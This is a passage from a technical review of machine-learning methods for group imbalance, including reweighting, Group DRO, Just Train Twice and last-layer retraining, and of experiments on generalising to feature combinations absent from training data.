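When the weights settle at positive constants, the linear models are guaranteed to reach zero training loss with small enough steps. Zhai and colleagues observed Group DRO's weights settling in a test with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, but did not prove that they always do. In that test, ordinary training, training with fixed weights and Group DRO all ended with the same parameters. The theorems may not cover a method whose weights keep fluctuating or that pushes some of them to zero. Subsetting gives the dropped examples a weight of exactly zero,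 so its lasting effect does not contradict the theorems.

The results for networks apply to very wide ones, which behave almost like linear models because their parameters hardly move from their starting values. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. They have no result for wide networks trained with the logistic loss and no penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds.

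### Stopping early, or fitting less closely

Early stopping preserves the effect of weights because training ends before that effect fades. To study what weights do in this early phase, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With weights, it improved on all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70.

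They explain this with a simplified model in which the network can place each training example anywhere. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn as the fastest, or 3.2 times for $R = 10$. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce that ratio to at most 1.41, however large $R$ is. The final fit is the same with or without these weights. The model describes only the training data, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. They have to check accuracy on held-out examples, including enough from the rare groups.

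Strong regularisation also restores the influence of the loss weights. Zhai and colleagues show that, for a wide network with the squared loss, if the regularised model reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary unregularised training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to worsen the training fit before the weights matter. Xu and colleagues add that strong regularisation also changes the margins, so the weights may regain their influence without the model getting better on new inputs.

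Last-layer retraining can have a similar effect without any penalty, because it refits few parameters and often cannot fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there, but that the usual choice is too small. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ the number of feature dimensions divided by the number of examples. For bell-shaped clusters of features and the squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

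$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

With a 20% minority and five examples per dimension, this gives a weight of 7, whereas the ratio of class sizes is 4. Once $\delta$ reaches twice the minority's share, no finite weight equalises the errors. Weighting can therefore fail when there are few examples per dimension, even before the data become separable.

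### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the loss's exponential tail and replace it. Their loss falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large scores $m$, so a weight multiplies the score, and this effect does not become negligible as scores grow. In the two-point example, the ratio of the two final scores is $(a/c)^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. For $a/c = 256$ and $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is 6.35 and the boundary stays at $-0.73$. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) derives the same exponent for high-dimensional data. A smaller $\alpha$ gives the loss a heavier tail, so the weights have a larger effect.

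This remedy restores the influence of weights, but it requires different weights from the usual ones. Wang and colleagues prove that $\alpha = 1$ gives good accuracy on two clusters of data, one with $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, when the weight on the smaller cluster is close to $\tau^3$. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% when the imbalance is severe enough. They also trained networks past the point of fitting every training image. One dataset had cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio, and the other had photographs of celebrities, with 33 images in the smallest group. Weights improved test accuracy with the new loss and had little effect with the standard one. Early stopping helped weighted training with both losses.

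Another approach keeps the exponential tail and adjusts the scores inside the loss. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in one formula. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a score $f$, their loss is

$$\ell = \omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\, e^{-\Delta_y\, y f}\right).$$

The factor $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ shifts the score, and $\Delta_y$ multiplies it. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, only $\Delta_y$ affects the final direction. On an exponential tail, shifting the score is equivalent to reweighting the loss, so the effect of the shift disappears too. With a smaller $\Delta$, the rare class's scores must grow further before its loss becomes small, which gives that class a larger margin. If the positive point in the two-point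 example has a third of the negative point's $\Delta$, the boundary ends at $-0.5$.

This gives developers a different control but does not make the weights any more effective. It also has a drawback. If all scores start at zero, the first training step is the same as with ordinary weights equal to $\Delta_y$, so the rare class initially counts for less. Kini and colleagues include the shift $\iota_y$ to offset this.

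### None of these changes reaches an absent group

All these remedies act through the losses of training examples, so, like ordinary weights, they cannot make up for missing examples. The theorem of Kini and colleagues assumes at least one example of each class, and Wang and colleagues assume that the training support covers every input in use. Zhai and colleagues note that Group DRO and related methods can only redistribute weight among the training examples.

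The theorem of Zhai and colleagues for wide networks with the squared loss holds for every input up to a fixed size, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Under its assumptions, reweighting does not help with those inputs, because a reweighted network and an ordinary one give nearly the same outputs on them. Byrd and Lipton found something similar when they tested their cat and dog networks on images from CIFAR-10's other eight classes, such as trucks and frogs. On average, 74% of the weightings agreed on the label of such an image, compared with 71% of the random starting points. The networks almost always classified images of random noise as cats, whatever the weights.

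## Which kinds of imbalance do reweighting and oversampling repair?

Reweighting helps many real classifiers because developers often stop training before its effect fades, or limit how closely the network fits its data. How much it helps depends on what is out of balance. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Balancing gave large gains when a label was rare or when an attribute misleadingly predicted the label. It gave none when attributes were absent from training, though this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

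### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

The datasets contain photographs, online comments, pairs of sentences, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, such as the size of the training steps. They chose the best combination on validation data, labelled examples kept aside for such choices, and then trained three models with it. They sorted the datasets by the kind of shift that dominated each one:

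- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in use. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- Class imbalance: one label is rare. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, about one training image in ten has the label "no finding".
- Attribute imbalance: an attribute is rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 7% of the second sentences contain a negation such as "never".
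- Absent attributes: some attributes, or some pairs of label and attribute, have no training examples. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass and water, and its training set lacks some of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues then divided each network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They trained each part with and without balancing. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

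| Kind of shift | Balancing the final classifier | Balancing the feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Absent attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Individual datasets show the same pattern. Oversampling the rare label raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert. Living17 tests whether a model recognises kinds of animal whose subtypes differ from those in training, as if a model trained on brown bears had to recognise polar bears as bears. Reweighting left worst-group accuracy at 27.7% on Living17 and lowered it from 35.0% to 25.0% on NICO++.

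### What class weights leave unbalanced

In these main experiments, the methods had no information about attributes, so they could balance only the labels. A formula that Yang and colleagues use to classify shifts helps explain the consequences. Rearranged as the odds between two labels, it reads

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y_1)}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y_2)} \times \frac{P(a \mid y_1, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid y_2, x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)}.$$

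On Waterbirds, the three factors are the evidence from the bird, the evidence from the background, and the relative frequency of the labels. About 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a land background favours "landbird" by about 19:1. Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common, so without any evidence from the bird, the odds against "waterbird" on land are 62:1. Class weights remove the label-frequency factor, which leaves odds of 19:1. On water, they even raise the odds in favour of "waterbird" from about 6:1 to 19:1. Group weights remove both the background and label-frequency factors. But if the training set has no waterbirds on land, the background factor is zero, and multiplying it by a weight still gives zero.

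Yang and colleagues also ran the methods with the attributes known, so that weights could balance whole groups. The table compares worst-group accuracies in the two settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, attributes unknown | Class weights | Ordinary training, attributes known | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.9% | 69.1% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 89.7% |
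| CivilComments | 63.2% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

When the attributes were known, the researchers also used the test set to choose the settings, which inflates the results. But choosing settings this way improved ordinary training by at most five points, so most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA must have come from weighting the right groups.

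The result for attribute imbalance needs the same correction. The three labels in MultiNLI are almost equally common, so class weights are close to one and can have little effect. The 0.0 in the earlier table shows that balancing labels does not help with rare attributes. Balancing the attributes themselves can help; oversampling by group raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 72.3%.

These gains came with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. On CelebA, group weights reduced the lowest precision for any label from 76.4% to 63.2%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across many methods and datasets. A content filter with the same problem would catch more of the rare threats but also delete more harmless messages.

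### How strong is the evidence on absent attributes?

The result on absent attributes comes from three datasets, and two of them could not have shown any effect of class weights. In Living17 and ImageNetBG, which tests whether models recognise objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, every label is equally common in training. All the class weights are therefore one, and reweighting is the same as ordinary training. Three different weighting schemes match ordinary training to the decimal on both datasets. The unchanged 27.7% on Living17 follows from the design of the experiment, so it is not evidence about whether reweighting helps when attributes are absent.

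Oversampling by class should also make no difference on Living17 on average, yet it scored 31.4%. Sampling details or the choice of settings can evidently produce differences of about four points.

On NICO++, reweighting scored exactly 25.0% on the worst group in all three runs. Each group was meant to have 50 test images, but 25% of 50 is 12.5, so the worst group must have been smaller. A drop of ten points there therefore means fewer than five photographs. The worst group may also have been a pair of object and setting that was rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

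The average of −0.4 is compatible with the argument that weights cannot replace missing examples, but it adds little support. Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds experiment is a better test because removing two groups was the only change. Last-layer retraining then went from best to worst.

In the Yang benchmark, the choice of pretraining data affected worst-group accuracy on NICO++ more than any loss weights did. When attributes were known and the last stage used ordinary training, a vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million images reached 20.0%. Pretraining on 14 million images raised this to 48.0%, and on 3.6 billion to 50.0%. These figures are also imprecise because the groups are small, but a rise of 28 points is hard to attribute to a few images. The larger collections may have contained some of the missing pairs.

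### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group weights inversely proportional to group size assume that small groups need the most help. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights by how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

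where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Their algorithm starts with equal weights $q_g$ that sum to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

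Suppose the losses on four groups are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates for each group would raise the last group's weight from 25% to 65%. In practice, its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weight then shifts towards whichever group now has the highest loss.

Like fixed weights, group DRO has little loss left to reweight once every training loss is near zero. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was the same as ordinary training's on CelebA, 41.1%, and less than a point better on MultiNLI, although it was 17 points better on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the L2 penalty on Waterbirds ten-thousandfold, so that the network could no longer fit every image. With ordinary training, the network stopped fitting the rare birds and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6% under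 the same penalty.

The model still overfit the rare group. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data, makes the algorithm keep fitting small groups after their training loss is already low. On Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

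With the penalty and the stopping time tuned for every method, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights recovered most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, they made results slightly worse, apparently because training focused on the rare group at the expense of the others. Better fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but neural network losses are not convex. In their example with two data points, the larger of the two losses can be reduced to 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average leaves it at 1.0.

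### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's mistakes instead. The method trains one network for a limited time, then trains a second network with extra copies of the training examples the first got wrong. The first network's training must stop early, because a network that fits all its training data makes no mistakes on it.

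On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These 49 images made up about 19% of its mistakes, while waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set. More than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these images because waterbirds are the rarer label. When the researchers left these images out of the extra copies, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method was correcting class imbalance as well as a spurious correlation.

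Replacing each misclassified image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the method works because the misclassified images contain a better mixture of groups, not because those particular images are especially informative.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
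| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice achieves most of the benefit of group DRO without needing group labels for the training set. However, it can only find mistakes on examples that are in the training set. If Waterbirds lacked the 240 images of birds on the unusual background, a first network that relied on the background would make no mistakes that reveal this reliance.

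### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues' version of last-layer retraining starts by training the whole network as usual. Developers then take labelled images that the network has not trained on, keep all those in the smallest group, and discard others at random until the groups are the same size. The network turns each remaining image into a list of features, and a new linear classifier learns to predict the label from these. The developers do this for ten random selections and average the resulting classifiers.

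On Waterbirds, the extra examples come from half of the validation set. The full set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so half has about 66, and a selection balanced across the four groups has about 264 images. That is a small number for training a network, but it can be enough to refit one layer.

The earlier model, which scores an image as $au + bv$, shows why this works. The feature extractor supplies $u$, which describes the bird, and $v$, which describes the background, and the last layer sets $a$ and $b$. In balanced data the background does not predict the label, so the best fit has $b$ close to zero. A real last layer has many more coefficients, but the same reasoning applies. The main condition for success is that the network has learned a feature that describes the bird, since otherwise the last layer has no $u$ to use. On Waterbirds, the network of Kirichenko and colleagues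 met this condition, since it classified most birds correctly once their backgrounds were grey.

This method balances using group labels, which are often expensive. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported that developers could do without most of these labels. They split the training set in two, trained a network on one half and refitted its last layer on the other, balancing the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% better than with class-balanced training on all the data. Both halves had the same shortage of rare groups, so LaBonte and colleagues called the improvement a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

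Two of the same researchers revisited the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025). The team first suspected that the training procedure was responsible. Long training can pull the features of all the training images in a class towards a single point, which would be determined mostly by the common groups. The features of new images would remain spread out, so refitting the last layer on them might lead to a fairer maximum-margin boundary. The experiments did not support this explanation. The features had not collapsed even after three times the usual amount of training, and the refitted layer had still not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

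Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the initial training and for the refitting, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave a clear improvement only when its data were better balanced than the initial training data. When the two were equally unbalanced, refitting gave no clear benefit over training the whole network on all the data, and when the refitting data were less balanced, it did harm.

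This explains most of the gain from refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiments had refitted it on validation images, in which each kind of bird is divided equally between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the labels also balanced the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison network had been weakened by oversampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse during long training. Refitting the last layer on a fixed set of features avoids this instability.

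The balanced validation images in Waterbirds probably also explain why last-layer retraining scored 89.0% on that dataset in the Yang benchmark, far more than any other method, even with attributes unknown. On CheXpert, it raised worst-group accuracy even more, from 41.7% to 75.8%, but oversampling the rare label did nearly as well. It scored about a point above ordinary training on CivilComments and about a point below it on Living17.

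Equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as Hill and colleagues made the groups more equal. They also leave open why ordinary training learns useful features of the bird when the background alone would classify most images correctly. Last-layer retraining depends on those features, and no theory yet predicts when ordinary training will learn them.

### Weights follow the groups that someone has named

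Every method here needs some description of the groups, and a poor description limits what the method can repair. Suppose that 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land were in bamboo and six were in broadleaf forest. Group weights would give the 56 images a quarter of the total weight, but the six broadleaf images would receive only 2.7% of the total. A network could do well on waterbirds in bamboo, fail on those in broadleaf forest, and still have respectable accuracy on waterbirds on land overall.

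But rough groups can be good enough. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one of toxic comments and one of harmless comments for each of eight identities mentioned, such as Muslim or female. Group DRO cannot use overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues gave it four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities. Worst-group accuracy on the original 16 groups still rose from 57.4% to 69.9%. Sagawa and colleagues also report that group DRO can keep its advantage when the groups are imperfect. Rough groups probably work when the same mistake, such as treating any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, affects all the finer groups inside them.

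Balancing the labels alone gave less consistent results on these comments. Liu and colleagues found that it performed comparably to group DRO. In the Yang benchmark, full class weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 59.3%, while weights based on the square root of class size raised it to 68.6%.

Group labels also matter for choosing a model. Just Train Twice requires none for its training set, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to decide when to stop training the first network and how many copies of the examples it misclassified to add. When they made those choices by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training tuned for the worst group. A small number of labels can be enough. With 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds, of which about 13 would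 show waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

Developers who have no group labels can use the task's class labels to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model across all 12 datasets. On average, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below that of the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points below.

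Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute may also increase its reliance on another. Yang and colleagues considered only one attribute in each dataset, but they cite earlier work that found this effect. If waterbird photographs were also mostly taken at dawn, a developer who balanced only the backgrounds could produce a classifier that relied on the light. Its accuracy on the four named groups would not reveal this if the test photographs had the same pattern.

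## What happens when a feature or combination never appears in training?

Loss reweighting can only act on examples in the training data, and the Yang benchmark is weak evidence about what happens when a feature or combination has none. Other researchers have built their training data from scratch, so they know exactly which combinations are missing. They can then compare the effect of adding more examples of what the data already contain with the effect of adding a few examples of the missing combinations.

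### Anna's mother and Ben's aunt

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained language models on questions that take two steps to answer. Each input has three symbols, or tokens. One function combines the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and another combines that value with the third token to give the answer:

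$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3).$$

The training data contain the inputs and the answers but not the intermediate values.

Questions about relatives have the same form. In "Anna's mother's job", the first two words identify a person and the third specifies which fact about her to give. Suppose Anna's mother and Ben's aunt are the same woman, and a model has only three training examples.

| Input | Answer | Status |
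|---|---|---|
| Anna, mother, birthplace | Lisbon | In training |
| Ben, aunt, birthplace | Lisbon | In training |
| Anna, mother, job | dentist | In training |
| Ben, aunt, job | ? | Covered |
| Anna, aunt, job | ? | Not covered |

"Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" share one context in the training data, the question about birthplace, where they have the same answer. Chang and colleagues call such fragments functionally equivalent. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can turn "Ben, aunt, job" into "Anna, mother, job", which is in the training data, and answer "dentist". No such swap connects "Anna, aunt, job" to a training example. All three words occur in training, each in its usual position, but the pair "Anna, aunt" never does, so the training data do not identify Anna's aunt.

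In the general definition, two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if they share at least $k$ different contexts in the training data and have the same answer in every context they share. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between two points whenever swapping equivalent fragments turns one input into the other. The $k$-coverage of a training set consists of the training inputs and every input that can be reached from one of them by following these lines.

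$k$ measures the strength of the evidence. One shared context could be a coincidence, since two different women may both come from Lisbon. At $k = 2$, "Ben, aunt, job" is no longer covered. To cover it, the training data would need another question, such as eye colour, with the same answer for both fragments.

Coverage depends only on which distinct inputs the training set contains. If a developer repeats the three examples 1,000 times, or multiplies their losses by 1,000, the two fragments still share only one context, and "Anna, aunt, job" is still outside the coverage.

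### Accuracy inside and outside coverage

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and defined the two functions by random tables. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table. About 61,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs use only the remaining entries, and 10,000 of these formed the training set. The model was a small, 96-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model.

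Accuracy on inputs that used at least one withheld entry stayed at about 1 in 50, the chance level, through 50,000 epochs. Among new inputs that used only the remaining entries, those still covered at high values of $k$ became accurate early in training, while those covered only at low values improved much later.

The chance-level result is not very surprising, because the table entries are random. Knowing some of them reveals almost nothing about the others, so no learner could have done much better than guessing. Chang and colleagues treat these inputs as a control. These inputs illustrate the argument about missing terms in the loss but hardly test it.

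The results inside the coverage are more informative because the model could have done better there. Even with 5,000 training examples, every test input that used only the available entries was covered at $k = 1$. A learner that relied on a single shared context would have needed no more data, but the network's accuracy on these inputs jumped from failure to complete success only at around 20,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, two fragments with the same intermediate value share about one context on average. Doubling the examples quadruples that overlap, to nearly four.

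The network's internal activations followed the same pattern. Where the evidence was strong, fragments with the same intermediate value had similar activations, and swapping in activations from another input changed the answer accordingly. For inputs outside the coverage, activations did not group by intermediate value.

Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the model, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how many examples each size needed to reach 99% accuracy on new inputs that used only the available entries, as the number of tokens rose from 50 to 200. For $n$ tokens, their theory predicts that the required number grows roughly as $n^c$, with

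$$c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}.$$

The required data grew as a power of the number of tokens, with measured exponents of 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for the small, medium and large models. The growth rate was therefore about the same even for a model with over 20 times as many parameters. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by about 4.8. These measurements apply only to inputs inside the coverage, so they do not show whether larger models do better outside it.

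In a harder version of the task, the second token also affected the second step directly. Two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share that token, so the same amount of data covers fewer inputs. Even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples, the model made many mistakes on the rest, and the model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 epochs, however, accuracy reached 96%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Very long training can evidently help when the data nearly determine the answers.

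### What random tables leave out

The main objection to this experiment is that random tables remove the regularities that large models exploit. Real relationships have many such regularities. If Carla is Dan's wife, then Dan is Carla's husband, so a learner that knows this about marriage can answer a question about Carla's husband without having seen "Carla" paired with "husband". "Mother" also means the same thing at both steps of "Anna's mother's mother", so a learner can apply what it knows about one step to the other.

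Chang and colleagues describe both of these routes to generalisation but deliberately exclude them. They define pattern matching as generalisation inside the coverage, so they attribute any success outside it to some other mechanism, and no such success could count against their boundary. Their experiment therefore shows the limit of pattern matching, not of everything neural networks can do.

The boundary is also hard to compute for ordinary text, because the substitution graph has a point for every possible input, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word messages. Developers can use the idea of shared contexts, but they can't calculate the coverage of a moderation dataset this way.

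A regularity helps only if the model uses it. Chang and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". We therefore need experiments on data with more structure than random tables to learn whether networks use the regularities in real inputs.

### More pictures or more combinations?

Pictures have such structure, because red looks much the same on a square as on a circle. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to recognise two properties at once, such as a digit and its colour, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. They chose the version of each network that was most accurate on the test combinations. Developers could not do this for a real gap, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

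In one experiment, each property, such as digit or colour, had three values, and each value appeared in two of its three possible combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on combinations they had seen. On the missing ones, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%, to well below the one in three expected from guessing. The networks apparently relied on colour, favouring digits they had seen in that colour.

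More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on two datasets, and used up to 120,000 images on two others. Accuracy on the missing combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on the familiar ones. This test was especially hard because each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, no number of such pictures can separate colour from shape. The same problem would arise in Waterbirds without its 240 unusual images.

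An experiment with photographs of real objects is a fairer test. Each value appeared in two combinations, so the photographs partly separated shape from colour, but adding more photographs still didn't help.

In a comparison with ten digits and ten colours, doubling the number of combinations helped, even though the number of training images stayed at 60,000.

| Combinations in training | Training images | Accuracy on missing combinations, ResNet-50 | Accuracy on missing combinations, vision transformer |
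|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

In the second row, each combination had only half as many images, yet both networks did much better. An accuracy of 95% on combinations that never appeared in training shows that a missing combination doesn't always lead to failure. With enough variety in the rest of the data, the networks learned to recognise digits and colours separately.

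### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues also proved that much less variety can be enough if a network's features have the right form. Suppose that the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and that this list is the sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape:

$$f(\text{red triangle}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}.$$

Take three colours and three shapes. The training data contain red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares, so each colour and each shape appears in two combinations. There are no red triangles, but simple arithmetic gives their features:

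$$f(\text{red circle}) - f(\text{blue circle}) + f(\text{blue triangle}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}.$$

The circle and the blue cancel. By the theorem, if each property has $n$ values, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that labels every missing combination correctly. For ten digits and ten colours, 20 combinations would be enough to label the other 80 correctly. The features of each combination must be exactly the sum of one part for each of its two values, and the parts for different values must be independent enough for the classifier to tell them apart (formally, together they must span $2n - 1$ dimensions).

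The proof also relies on arranging the combinations in a single chain that passes through every value. Suppose red and blue appear only on squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only on triangles and stars. Each value could still appear in two combinations, but no sum of known pictures gives a red triangle. A classifier could also tell red from green by shape alone. Chang's substitution graph similarly requires a chain of known examples to connect a new input to the training data.

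The theorem assumes that the features already add up. Networks trained from scratch developed such features only gradually:

- With fewer than about 10% of the combinations in training, the features did not separate the properties well, and accuracy on missing combinations was close to chance.
- With 25% to 75%, a classifier trained on all the combinations could read both properties from the features, but accuracy on missing combinations was only 60% to 80%.
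- With more than 75%, the features were close to additive, and accuracy on missing combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

These networks had to see most of the combinations before they developed the features that would have made two per value sufficient.

Pretrained networks have an advantage. Uselis and colleagues tested features from several, including CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. They estimated the parts for each value from two combinations, then used those parts to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property, but no network was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and size.

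The networks also benefited from more varied data in the last stage of training. On a dataset of abstract shapes, a small classifier trained on DINOv2's features scored 70% on unseen combinations after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 95% after training on 93% of them. Pretraining data also have gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most of the adjective-noun pairs the researchers checked never appeared.

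In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same team (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argue that, under standard training, additive features are necessary, not just helpful, for generalising to unseen combinations. They add that the parts for different properties must be at right angles to each other. CLIP, DINO and SigLIP partly had this structure, and the closer they came to it, the better they did on unseen combinations.

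### New sequences of familiar steps

Computer programs combine parts by applying one operation after another. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested whether transformers can predict the output of a new sequence of familiar operations. They began with six substitution codes, each of which replaces every letter with another using a random table. They trained small transformers on most of the possible sequences and tested them on the rest.

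Models trained to produce only the final output scored 0% on unseen sequences throughout training, even on sequences of two codes. Accuracy stayed at 0% with more example strings for each training sequence. The same models scored 90% to 100% on new strings with familiar sequences.

This failure reveals more than the chance-level result with random tables, because the training data usually contained enough information. For example, if "code 1, then code 2" is missing but the data include "1 then 4", "3 then 4" and "3 then 2", a learner can apply "1 then 4", undo "3 then 4", and apply "3 then 2". Codes 3 and 4 cancel, which leaves "1 then 2", by the same arithmetic as for the red triangle. The training set held 24 of the 30 possible two-code sequences, so such routes were rarely missing. A learner that assumed the task had two separate steps could have worked out the answer, but the networks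 fit the data in a different way.

Models trained to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect on unseen sequences. Their training data also included these intermediate results, which showed what each code does by itself.

Models that produce only the final output can seem to generalise to a new sequence of operations when they have already learned its effect from an equivalent sequence in training. Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that leaves the text unchanged. Moving it to another position creates a new sequence with the same effect, and accuracy on new sequences rose from zero to nearly 100%. With ordinary text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, accuracy rose from near zero to roughly 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training went from none to all.

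The effect also appeared in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a pretrained language model. Pruthi and colleagues trained it further to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on a set of test functions improved substantially if the additional data included other programs for the same functions, but only slightly otherwise. The researchers could not control every other difference between real programs, so this evidence is weaker than that from the artificial tasks.

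The operations also have to appear in the right places. Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for how well the training data represent each operation in each position, and next to each other operation. For sequences of $m$ operations, they measure the mismatch in positions by

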